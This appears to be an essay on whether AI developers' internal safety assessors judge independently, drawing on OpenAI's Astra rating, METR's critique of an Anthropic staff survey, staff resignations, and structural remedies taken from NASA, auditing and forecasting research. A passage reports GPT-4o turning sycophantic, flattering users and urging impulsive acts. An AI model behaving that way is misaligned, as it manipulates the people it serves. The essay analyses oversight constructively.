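OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause in that run as following the break-in. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and announced the formal rating in the same document on 1 September, so the pause cannot have been a response to the formal rating. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

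The preliminary finding still disrupted work at OpenAI. Many Astra workloads remained paused on 18 August, and the company began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff who reported the finding on 7 August could have expected it to slow their colleagues down.

But the evidence for the rating would have made a lower one hard to defend, even for an assessor who badly wanted it. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. The rating also helped advertise to customers and future shareholders that OpenAI had an exceptionally capable model.

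The harder judgment was whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also had other defences, including monitoring, and concluded that all these safeguards together sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. That may be correct, but a biased assessor could have written the same conclusion as an independent one. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in October, after it failed the company's safety tests, is better evidence of independent judgment because it meant giving up a launch. But if the tests had a fixed pass mark, the decision might show only that OpenAI followed its own rule.

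### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Overruled advice looks like good evidence of independence, because it shows that an adviser disagreed with her managers. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the company's decision to launch a model update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April, began reversing it on 28 April, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

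None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the testers' suspicion. The managers had to weigh a vague feeling against favourable numbers. Their decision was a mistake, but it doesn't show that they ignored a clear warning.

OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers, so they were judging work close to their own. They still noticed a fault that the tests had missed, which shows that at least some people who build models can criticise them.

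The case is weaker evidence about how independent the testers usually were. Outsiders heard about their doubts because the update failed publicly within days. If testers thought half of all updates felt slightly off, there was an even chance they would doubt this one, whether or not they had noticed a real problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but did not say how often testers had objected to the ones that caused no trouble.

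As far as outsiders know, the testers suffered little for raising this objection. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. A tester who expresses a doubt may now delay a launch, so speaking up will be better evidence of her independence than before.

If a company has no record of overruling its safety staff's advice, its executives may accept every recommendation, or the staff may have learned to recommend only what executives will accept. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already receive employees' comments on each risk report. To help readers tell which explanation is right, the company could publish how many commenters thought a risk rating was too low, how many thought it was too high, and how many ratings changed as a result.

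### METR's disagreement over a staff survey

In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, although a 45% chance would hardly support a rating of "very low".

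Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The public report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

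METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The procedure could bias the result even without pressure, because the company questioned only the people with alarming answers. If two of the other eleven had misunderstood the question and given falsely reassuring answers, nobody would have found out. An auditor would introduce a similar bias by accepting a reassuring letter from a late payer but demanding confirmation of bad news.

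Several other features of the survey could have made the model look less capable. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. A label above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". The public report also left out "modest" from its description of the software improvements, which made the survey's result sound slightly stronger than it was.

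Counting the selective follow-up and the missing answer, that makes five flaws that all favoured the reassuring conclusion. If each had been equally likely to point either way, the chance of this would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

That overstates the case for bias, since the same people probably wrote both the title and the label, and METR was looking especially for reasons the risk might be higher. Still, reviewers could check for bias by recording the direction of every error they find, because careless assessors should err in both directions, while biased ones should err mostly in one.

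Anthropic gave METR further information during the review, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR thought this was meaningful evidence of a lower risk. METR also expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the public report, restoring the word "modest" and making clear that one person had not answered the question. It wrote a second version of its review that assumed these corrections, but advised readers to rely on the first. Anthropic's log of policy changes lists no such revision up to 26 May, although the company could have corrected the report without logging it.

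Neither correction would have fixed the survey. METR recommended asking more people, using neutral wording, and letting respondents give any percentage or at least choose "very unlikely", meaning below 1%. It also criticised the argument the survey was meant to support. Ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its overall direction.

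METR's agreement with Anthropic about the risk is weak evidence of Anthropic's independence. METR relied heavily on evidence beyond the original report, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. When a model is safe, even a biased assessor can give the right answer, so an outside reviewer learns more by examining how the assessor reached it.

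### Testing judgment with the names changed

A direct test of independence would vary an assessor's stake while keeping the evidence the same. A developer could give all its assessors the same test results and descriptions of safeguards, but tell half of them that the model is the company's own and half that it belongs to a rival. If the first group judges the safeguards adequate more often, being told who owns the model has affected the assessors' judgment.

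Testing whether assessors favor their own company would need many judgments. Suppose they accept 80% of the files when they carry their own company's name and 60% when they carry a rival's. The company would need about 80 judgments in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference statistically. It makes far too few release decisions for that, but it could ask assessors to judge short extracts from old tests.

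Assessors might recognise their own company's work, or guess the test's purpose and behave better than usual. The test would also miss a bias that applies equally to every developer's models. But it would measure independence in fact, and the company could run it without publishing secrets.

### What people gave up when they left

A resignation can be strong evidence about the person who resigns, particularly if leaving costs them money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

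Coxon was not one of Anthropic's safety staff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that racing would force it to do so later. His departure therefore shows that he was willing to lose money over his view of the industry, but does not reveal a flaw in any particular risk assessment.

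Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety. He described safety researchers who felt trapped in the race by a version of "better us than them". International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels was also moving into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

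Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in 2024, then joined Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) called the main beneficiary of such moves. An employee who leaves for a competitor may be acting on principle, but may also have a good job waiting and a reason to think well of the new employer.

Other departures are too ambiguous to be evidence for or against independence. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving, according to CNN (2026). People also leave because they are tired or have a better offer, and many who judge independently stay. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how independent a company's safety staff are.

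### Who is left

A departure can be evidence of one person's independence and still make the remaining staff less independent as a group. "The People Make the Place" (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, proposes that organisations in general attract people who like what the organisation does, select applicants who seem to fit, and lose those who don't. Over time the remaining members become more alike, even if nobody changes their mind.

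The best-known test of the theory supports its main prediction. In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain. The study compared them only once, so it cannot show whether they were alike when they arrived, grew alike at work, or were alike because those who differed had left.

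Evidence on who leaves is more mixed. Susan Jackson and colleagues followed 93 top management teams at American banking companies for four years and reported in 1991 that teams with more varied backgrounds had higher turnover. A 2005 review by Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that people who fit poorly with their organisation were fairly likely to want to leave, but poor fit was only weakly linked to actually leaving. This research makes the process plausible at an AI developer but doesn't show how strong it is there, because none of the studies measured opinions about AI risk.

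Even a few departures could make it less likely that a sceptic reviews a model. Suppose a company has ten assessors, four of whom are sceptical of its safety claims, and chooses three at random to review each model. The chance that a panel includes at least one sceptic is 83%. If two sceptics resign and the company replaces them with people who trust its claims, the chance falls to 53%, even though nobody's judgment has changed. Dismissing the two sceptics would have the same effect, whatever the reason.

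The theory also suggests that people will sort themselves between companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports how Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, compared the two. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first. If he is right, moves like Leike's could leave OpenAI with fewer worried staff and Anthropic with more staff who respond to the worry in the same way. But this is one person's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

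Some employees who speak publicly about the danger have stayed at their companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and stayed. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

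These people still had jobs to lose, so their statements are better evidence about current staff than a resignation is. However, Anthropic's leaders have also warned of extinction, so an employee who repeats the warning is not contradicting them. A serving assessor would provide much stronger evidence of independence by saying publicly that the company's latest risk report was too optimistic and identifying the rating she would change.

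## Whether formal structure can correct biased judgment

An assessor who publicly disputed her company's risk rating would need protection from dismissal, but that protection would not correct the judgment of a colleague who sincerely believed a wrong rating. A sceptic can therefore argue that formal rules do not correct biased judgment.

1. The most serious bias in safety staff lies in what they sincerely believe.
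2. Formal structure changes people's pay, reporting lines and powers.
3. Changing these things does not change what people believe.
4. Formal structure therefore improves independence in appearance more than independence in fact.

Some of the experiments support the sceptic's doubt that formal structure can correct biased judgment. Agents on a fixed fee still valued E-Settle in their clients' favour, and asking law students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect. But Max Bazerman and his colleagues, whose research the sceptic would cite, concluded from it in 2002 that stricter structural rules were needed, including fixed contracts that a client could not cancel.

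### Testing the premises

Some biased assessments are sincere, but others misstate what the assessor believes. Many people who agreed with a wrong majority in Solomon Asch's experiments could see the right answer. Similarly, an assessor who thinks a risk is moderate but says "low" in a meeting has no false belief to correct. Nobody knows how often this happens at AI developers.

Besides pay, reporting lines and powers, formal structure can determine what assessors see, when they must commit to an estimate, and who will read their reasons. Some of these do affect beliefs. In the motorcycle experiments, pairs who read the testimony before learning their roles settled more often, and listing the weaknesses in one's own case cut the gap between the two sides by nearly four-fifths.

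Even if no rule could change a belief, formal rules could still correct biased judgment. A teacher who marks exams without seeing the names can't favour particular students, even though she may still have favourites. A safety team can use similar rules to change how people form a judgment, which is different from protecting someone who already disagrees.

### Caputo's proposal for protected posts

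In 2024 Caputo proposed that AI developers treat their internal safety bodies more like independent government agencies. At OpenAI, the chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. So if the board wanted to check him, it depended on information from people he had picked.

Caputo suggested requiring the board to approve the appointments of these members and of the Preparedness team that tested the models, and protecting both groups from removal. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

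Removal protection reduces the intimidation threat. Separate funding reduces the self-interest threat from salaries and budgets, though not from shares. Board approval makes it harder for a chief executive to appoint only people who agree with him. But a member who sincerely agrees with him would be just as secure in her post as one who doesn't.

Caputo accepts that protected bodies would slow a company down and use money it could spend on beneficial products. He notes that American courts have become less tolerant of independent agencies for much the same reasons since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. He thinks independence matters more inside an AI company, because the company's need for profit can conflict with the public good.

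OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 suggests what removal protection could add. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI told her she was being fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had later asked IT to remove it. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. If the three researchers had held protected posts, OpenAI could still have dismissed them for misconduct, but it would have had to put its reasons in writing and convince the board. Their former colleagues would then have a clearer idea of what they could safely do.

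### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board can protect safety staff only if it can win a dispute with the chief executive, and OpenAI's board lost one after it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but the board hurried the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded, according to OpenAI's published summary, that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman. It also found that they had not held a full inquiry or warned important stakeholders, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

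Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back under a new board within five days of his dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had by then promised to do everything he could to reunite the company.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management. Yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports her later remark that the company would probably have fallen apart without him. She could consistently believe both that her complaints were justified and that removing him would wreck the company.

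Dismissing a chief executive is so disruptive that even people who share the board's concerns may oppose it. Boards and safety bodies probably have more need of smaller powers, such as the power to refuse a launch, delay it for a month or order an outside review. Few employees would threaten to resign over the use of these powers.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety had not motivated the directors. However, a committee of the new board commissioned the review, and only its summary is public.

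Assessors who are protected from removal also need to see the models. In sworn testimony made public in May 2026, Murati said Altman had once incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Protection from removal would not have helped that board's members if the model never reached them. A developer could close this gap by forbidding any launch without the safety board's written decision, so that nobody has to rely on an executive's word.

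### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

Seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this mainly as a maintenance problem.

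The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the engineering standards, have sole power to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA then created such an authority under its chief engineer.

In the summer of 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision further, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely.

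The objectors lost, but the public knew who had objected and why, and Griffin had to defend taking the risk himself. By contrast, the Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had lost their argument on a private conference call.

The shuttle's later record cannot show how much the authority helped. Before and including Columbia's last flight, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of completing the remaining 22 flights without a loss was

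0.982²² ≈ 67%,

so a good record was likely even if nothing had improved.

An AI developer could give one person sole power to waive a safety threshold and keep that person out of launch planning. At Anthropic, by contrast, the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and helps decide on deployment. Separating these roles would reduce the pressure of a launch date. It would do less to correct a shared idea of what is normal. NASA managers came to see foam shedding from the space shuttle as harmless, and an official who shares such a belief will grant the waiver.

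### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that structure can change what assessors report. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 plants. For two years, they assigned each of these plants a random auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

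Under the ordinary terms, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The new terms cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and the new terms at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest people.

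Duflo and colleagues connect the experiment to the claim by Bazerman and his colleagues that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. The experiment is a limited test of that claim because much of the false reporting seems to have been deliberate, and removing a reason to lie is easier than correcting a sincere mistake. Readings clustered just below the legal limit. Plants under the ordinary terms paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than proper measurement would usually cost, so some auditors probably took no readings at all. The researchers also introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

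A developer could copy most of the package. A board committee would draw reviewers by lot from a qualified pool and pay them from a fixed budget, and an outside laboratory would rerun a random fifth of their tests. If a reviewer shaded ten results, the chance that the laboratory would recheck at least one of them would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Drawing reviewers by lot from a pool would reduce both self-interest and intimidation, because the people who built the model could neither reward a lenient reviewer nor drop a strict one. It would not correct a belief that everyone in the pool shared. The laboratory could check only test results, since it could not rerun an estimate of how a rival will respond to a release.

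### Hiding the answer

Physicists often hope for a particular result, and some guard against this with blind analysis, which means hiding the answer from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. Researchers at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, did this when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the clock that timed the measurements to a secret frequency, which was kept in a sealed envelope. The team needed the frequency to work out the true result, and it opened the envelope in 2021, after fixing its methods. Until then, team members who hoped for a particular result couldn't tell which choices of method would produce it.

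Safety staff make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets, which broken questions to discard, and how hard to try to draw out an ability. If they make these decisions after seeing the scores, they can stop as soon as the result is reassuring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established risk standards already expect an organisation to set its criteria before judging the risk against them.

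Evidence from medicine suggests that formal rules can do much to correct biased judgment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

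A safety team could write down its pass marks and scoring rules before testing, then mix the new model's answers with those of its predecessor and of a model trained to misbehave. A colleague outside the team would label the models A, B and C and keep the key. The scorers would rate all three before learning which was which.

Blind scoring protects against any bias that depends on knowing whose model is being scored. An assessor's shares, pride or faith in the mission cannot influence a score if she doesn't know which score would help. But blind scoring cannot improve a badly designed test. An engineer who thought only of English speakers would settle on an English-only test in advance and score it without bias. Blinding can also fail if scorers recognise a much more capable model by its answers.

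### Answering to an unknown audience

Simply telling assessors that they will have to justify their conclusions is less reliable. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999, and Tetlock and Mellers later described the findings as a patchwork in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Accountability sometimes led people to estimate probabilities more accurately and take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made them defensive or more attached to a failing investment.

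Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability to a respected audience whose views people cannot guess does help, but only if they know about it before they decide and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

An ordinary launch meeting does not satisfy these conditions, because everyone knows that the executives hope to launch and some of those present have already vouched for the model. A company could instead have each assessor write down a probability and her reasons before any discussion. She would not learn who was on the panel reading them until afterwards, and she could revise her estimate later without penalty. This mainly reduces conformity, which is part of the familiarity threat. It also reduces intimidation if managers see the estimates without the names. It does not correct assumptions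 that an assessor sincerely shares with her colleagues, because she will still write them down.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts judging whether countries are building nuclear weapons. The analyst most afraid of missing a case raises the most false alarms. Similarly, a developer would get more warnings from its safety staff if it punished missed dangers and fewer if it punished delays, but neither policy would make the staff better at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

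### Scoring forecasts

To find out who is better at telling them apart, a company can score its assessors' forecasts. A common method is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast probability, so lower scores are better.

Suppose an assessor gives each of 20 releases a 5% chance that outsiders will break its safeguards within a month, and they break five. Her average score is

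(5 × 0.95² + 15 × 0.05²) / 20 ≈ 0.23.

A colleague who said 25% each time scores 0.19. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the confident assessor.

At one major release every 110 days, 20 releases would take six years, so the company would also need forecasts of smaller events, such as next week's test scores. Regular scoring gives an overconfident assessor evidence against her own judgment. The agents in the E-Settle experiments never had such evidence. Scoring can correct sincere beliefs, whichever threat to independence produced them.

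Tetlock and Mellers describe several ways scoring can go wrong. People can look more accurate than they are by choosing easy questions. A correct warning can also look mistaken because somebody acted on it. If an assessor predicts that outsiders will break a filter and the engineers then repair it, her forecast will look too pessimistic. The company could avoid this by scoring her prediction on a saved copy of the original filter. But nobody can usefully score the estimates that matter most, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

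### Real and assigned dissent

Assessors who share a belief may not notice it until someone who rejects it joins the discussion. A company can ask a member of the team to play devil's advocate, but Nemeth and colleagues described this as a poor substitute for sincere dissent. In their experiment, the sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate whether the group knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that the advocate did not, or didn't know.

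Disagreement also affects which evidence people look for. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that an assigned dissenter still helped a little, and that the bias was stronger in groups with a directive leader. Combining real disagreement with a devil's advocate may work best. In an experiment by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, groups divided money between two options over several rounds. They were less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

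A company could use the assessors' written estimates to see who disagrees. It could then require that at least one reviewer be someone whose estimate was well above the average, and print her objections in the public report with the authors' reply. It could withhold her name if she feared reprisals.

Publishing dissent matters because summaries tend to omit it. In October 2002 a classified American intelligence assessment recorded the State Department's doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the public version omitted them. Publishing dissent would reduce conformity and give report writers a reason to answer objections, but it would not help if every sceptic had already left the company.

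### Five practices for a safety team

| Practice | Threats it mainly reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the reviewers, and a laboratory reruns some tests | Self-interest and intimidation | Beliefs that everyone in the pool shares |
| The team fixes thresholds first and scores models without knowing which is which | Self-interest, self-review, advocacy and familiarity, during scoring | Badly designed tests |
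| Assessors write estimates before any discussion | Familiarity, especially conformity | Assumptions they already shared |
| The company scores forecasts | Sincere overconfidence from any threat | Rare disasters that nobody can score |
| The company publishes real dissent | Familiarity and advocacy | A shortage of people who disagree |

None of these practices requires a new law, and a small developer could start using written estimates right away. These practices would not replace an internal audit team or the rotation of assessors, which bring in people who have fewer of their own past judgments to defend.

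### When rules become ritual

A company can follow all five practices without improving a single judgment. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that rules about process will become "bureaucratic rituals" used mainly to deflect outside critics. A safety team might set thresholds that no model will ever reach. Its members might agree on their estimates before writing them down separately, or keep choosing a dissenter whose objections are mild. Readers would then trust the reports more without having better reason to, as the sceptic predicted.

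Gujarat's original audit system was a ritual of this sort. Audit teams had to include people with relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Despite these rules, nearly three in ten audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit, and hardly anyone went back to measure again.

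A developer can test whether its review procedure catches errors. American airports screen every passenger, but in tests reported in 2015, undercover investigators got fake bombs and weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A developer could occasionally plant a serious error in a risk assessment, without telling the reviewers, and count how often anyone objects.
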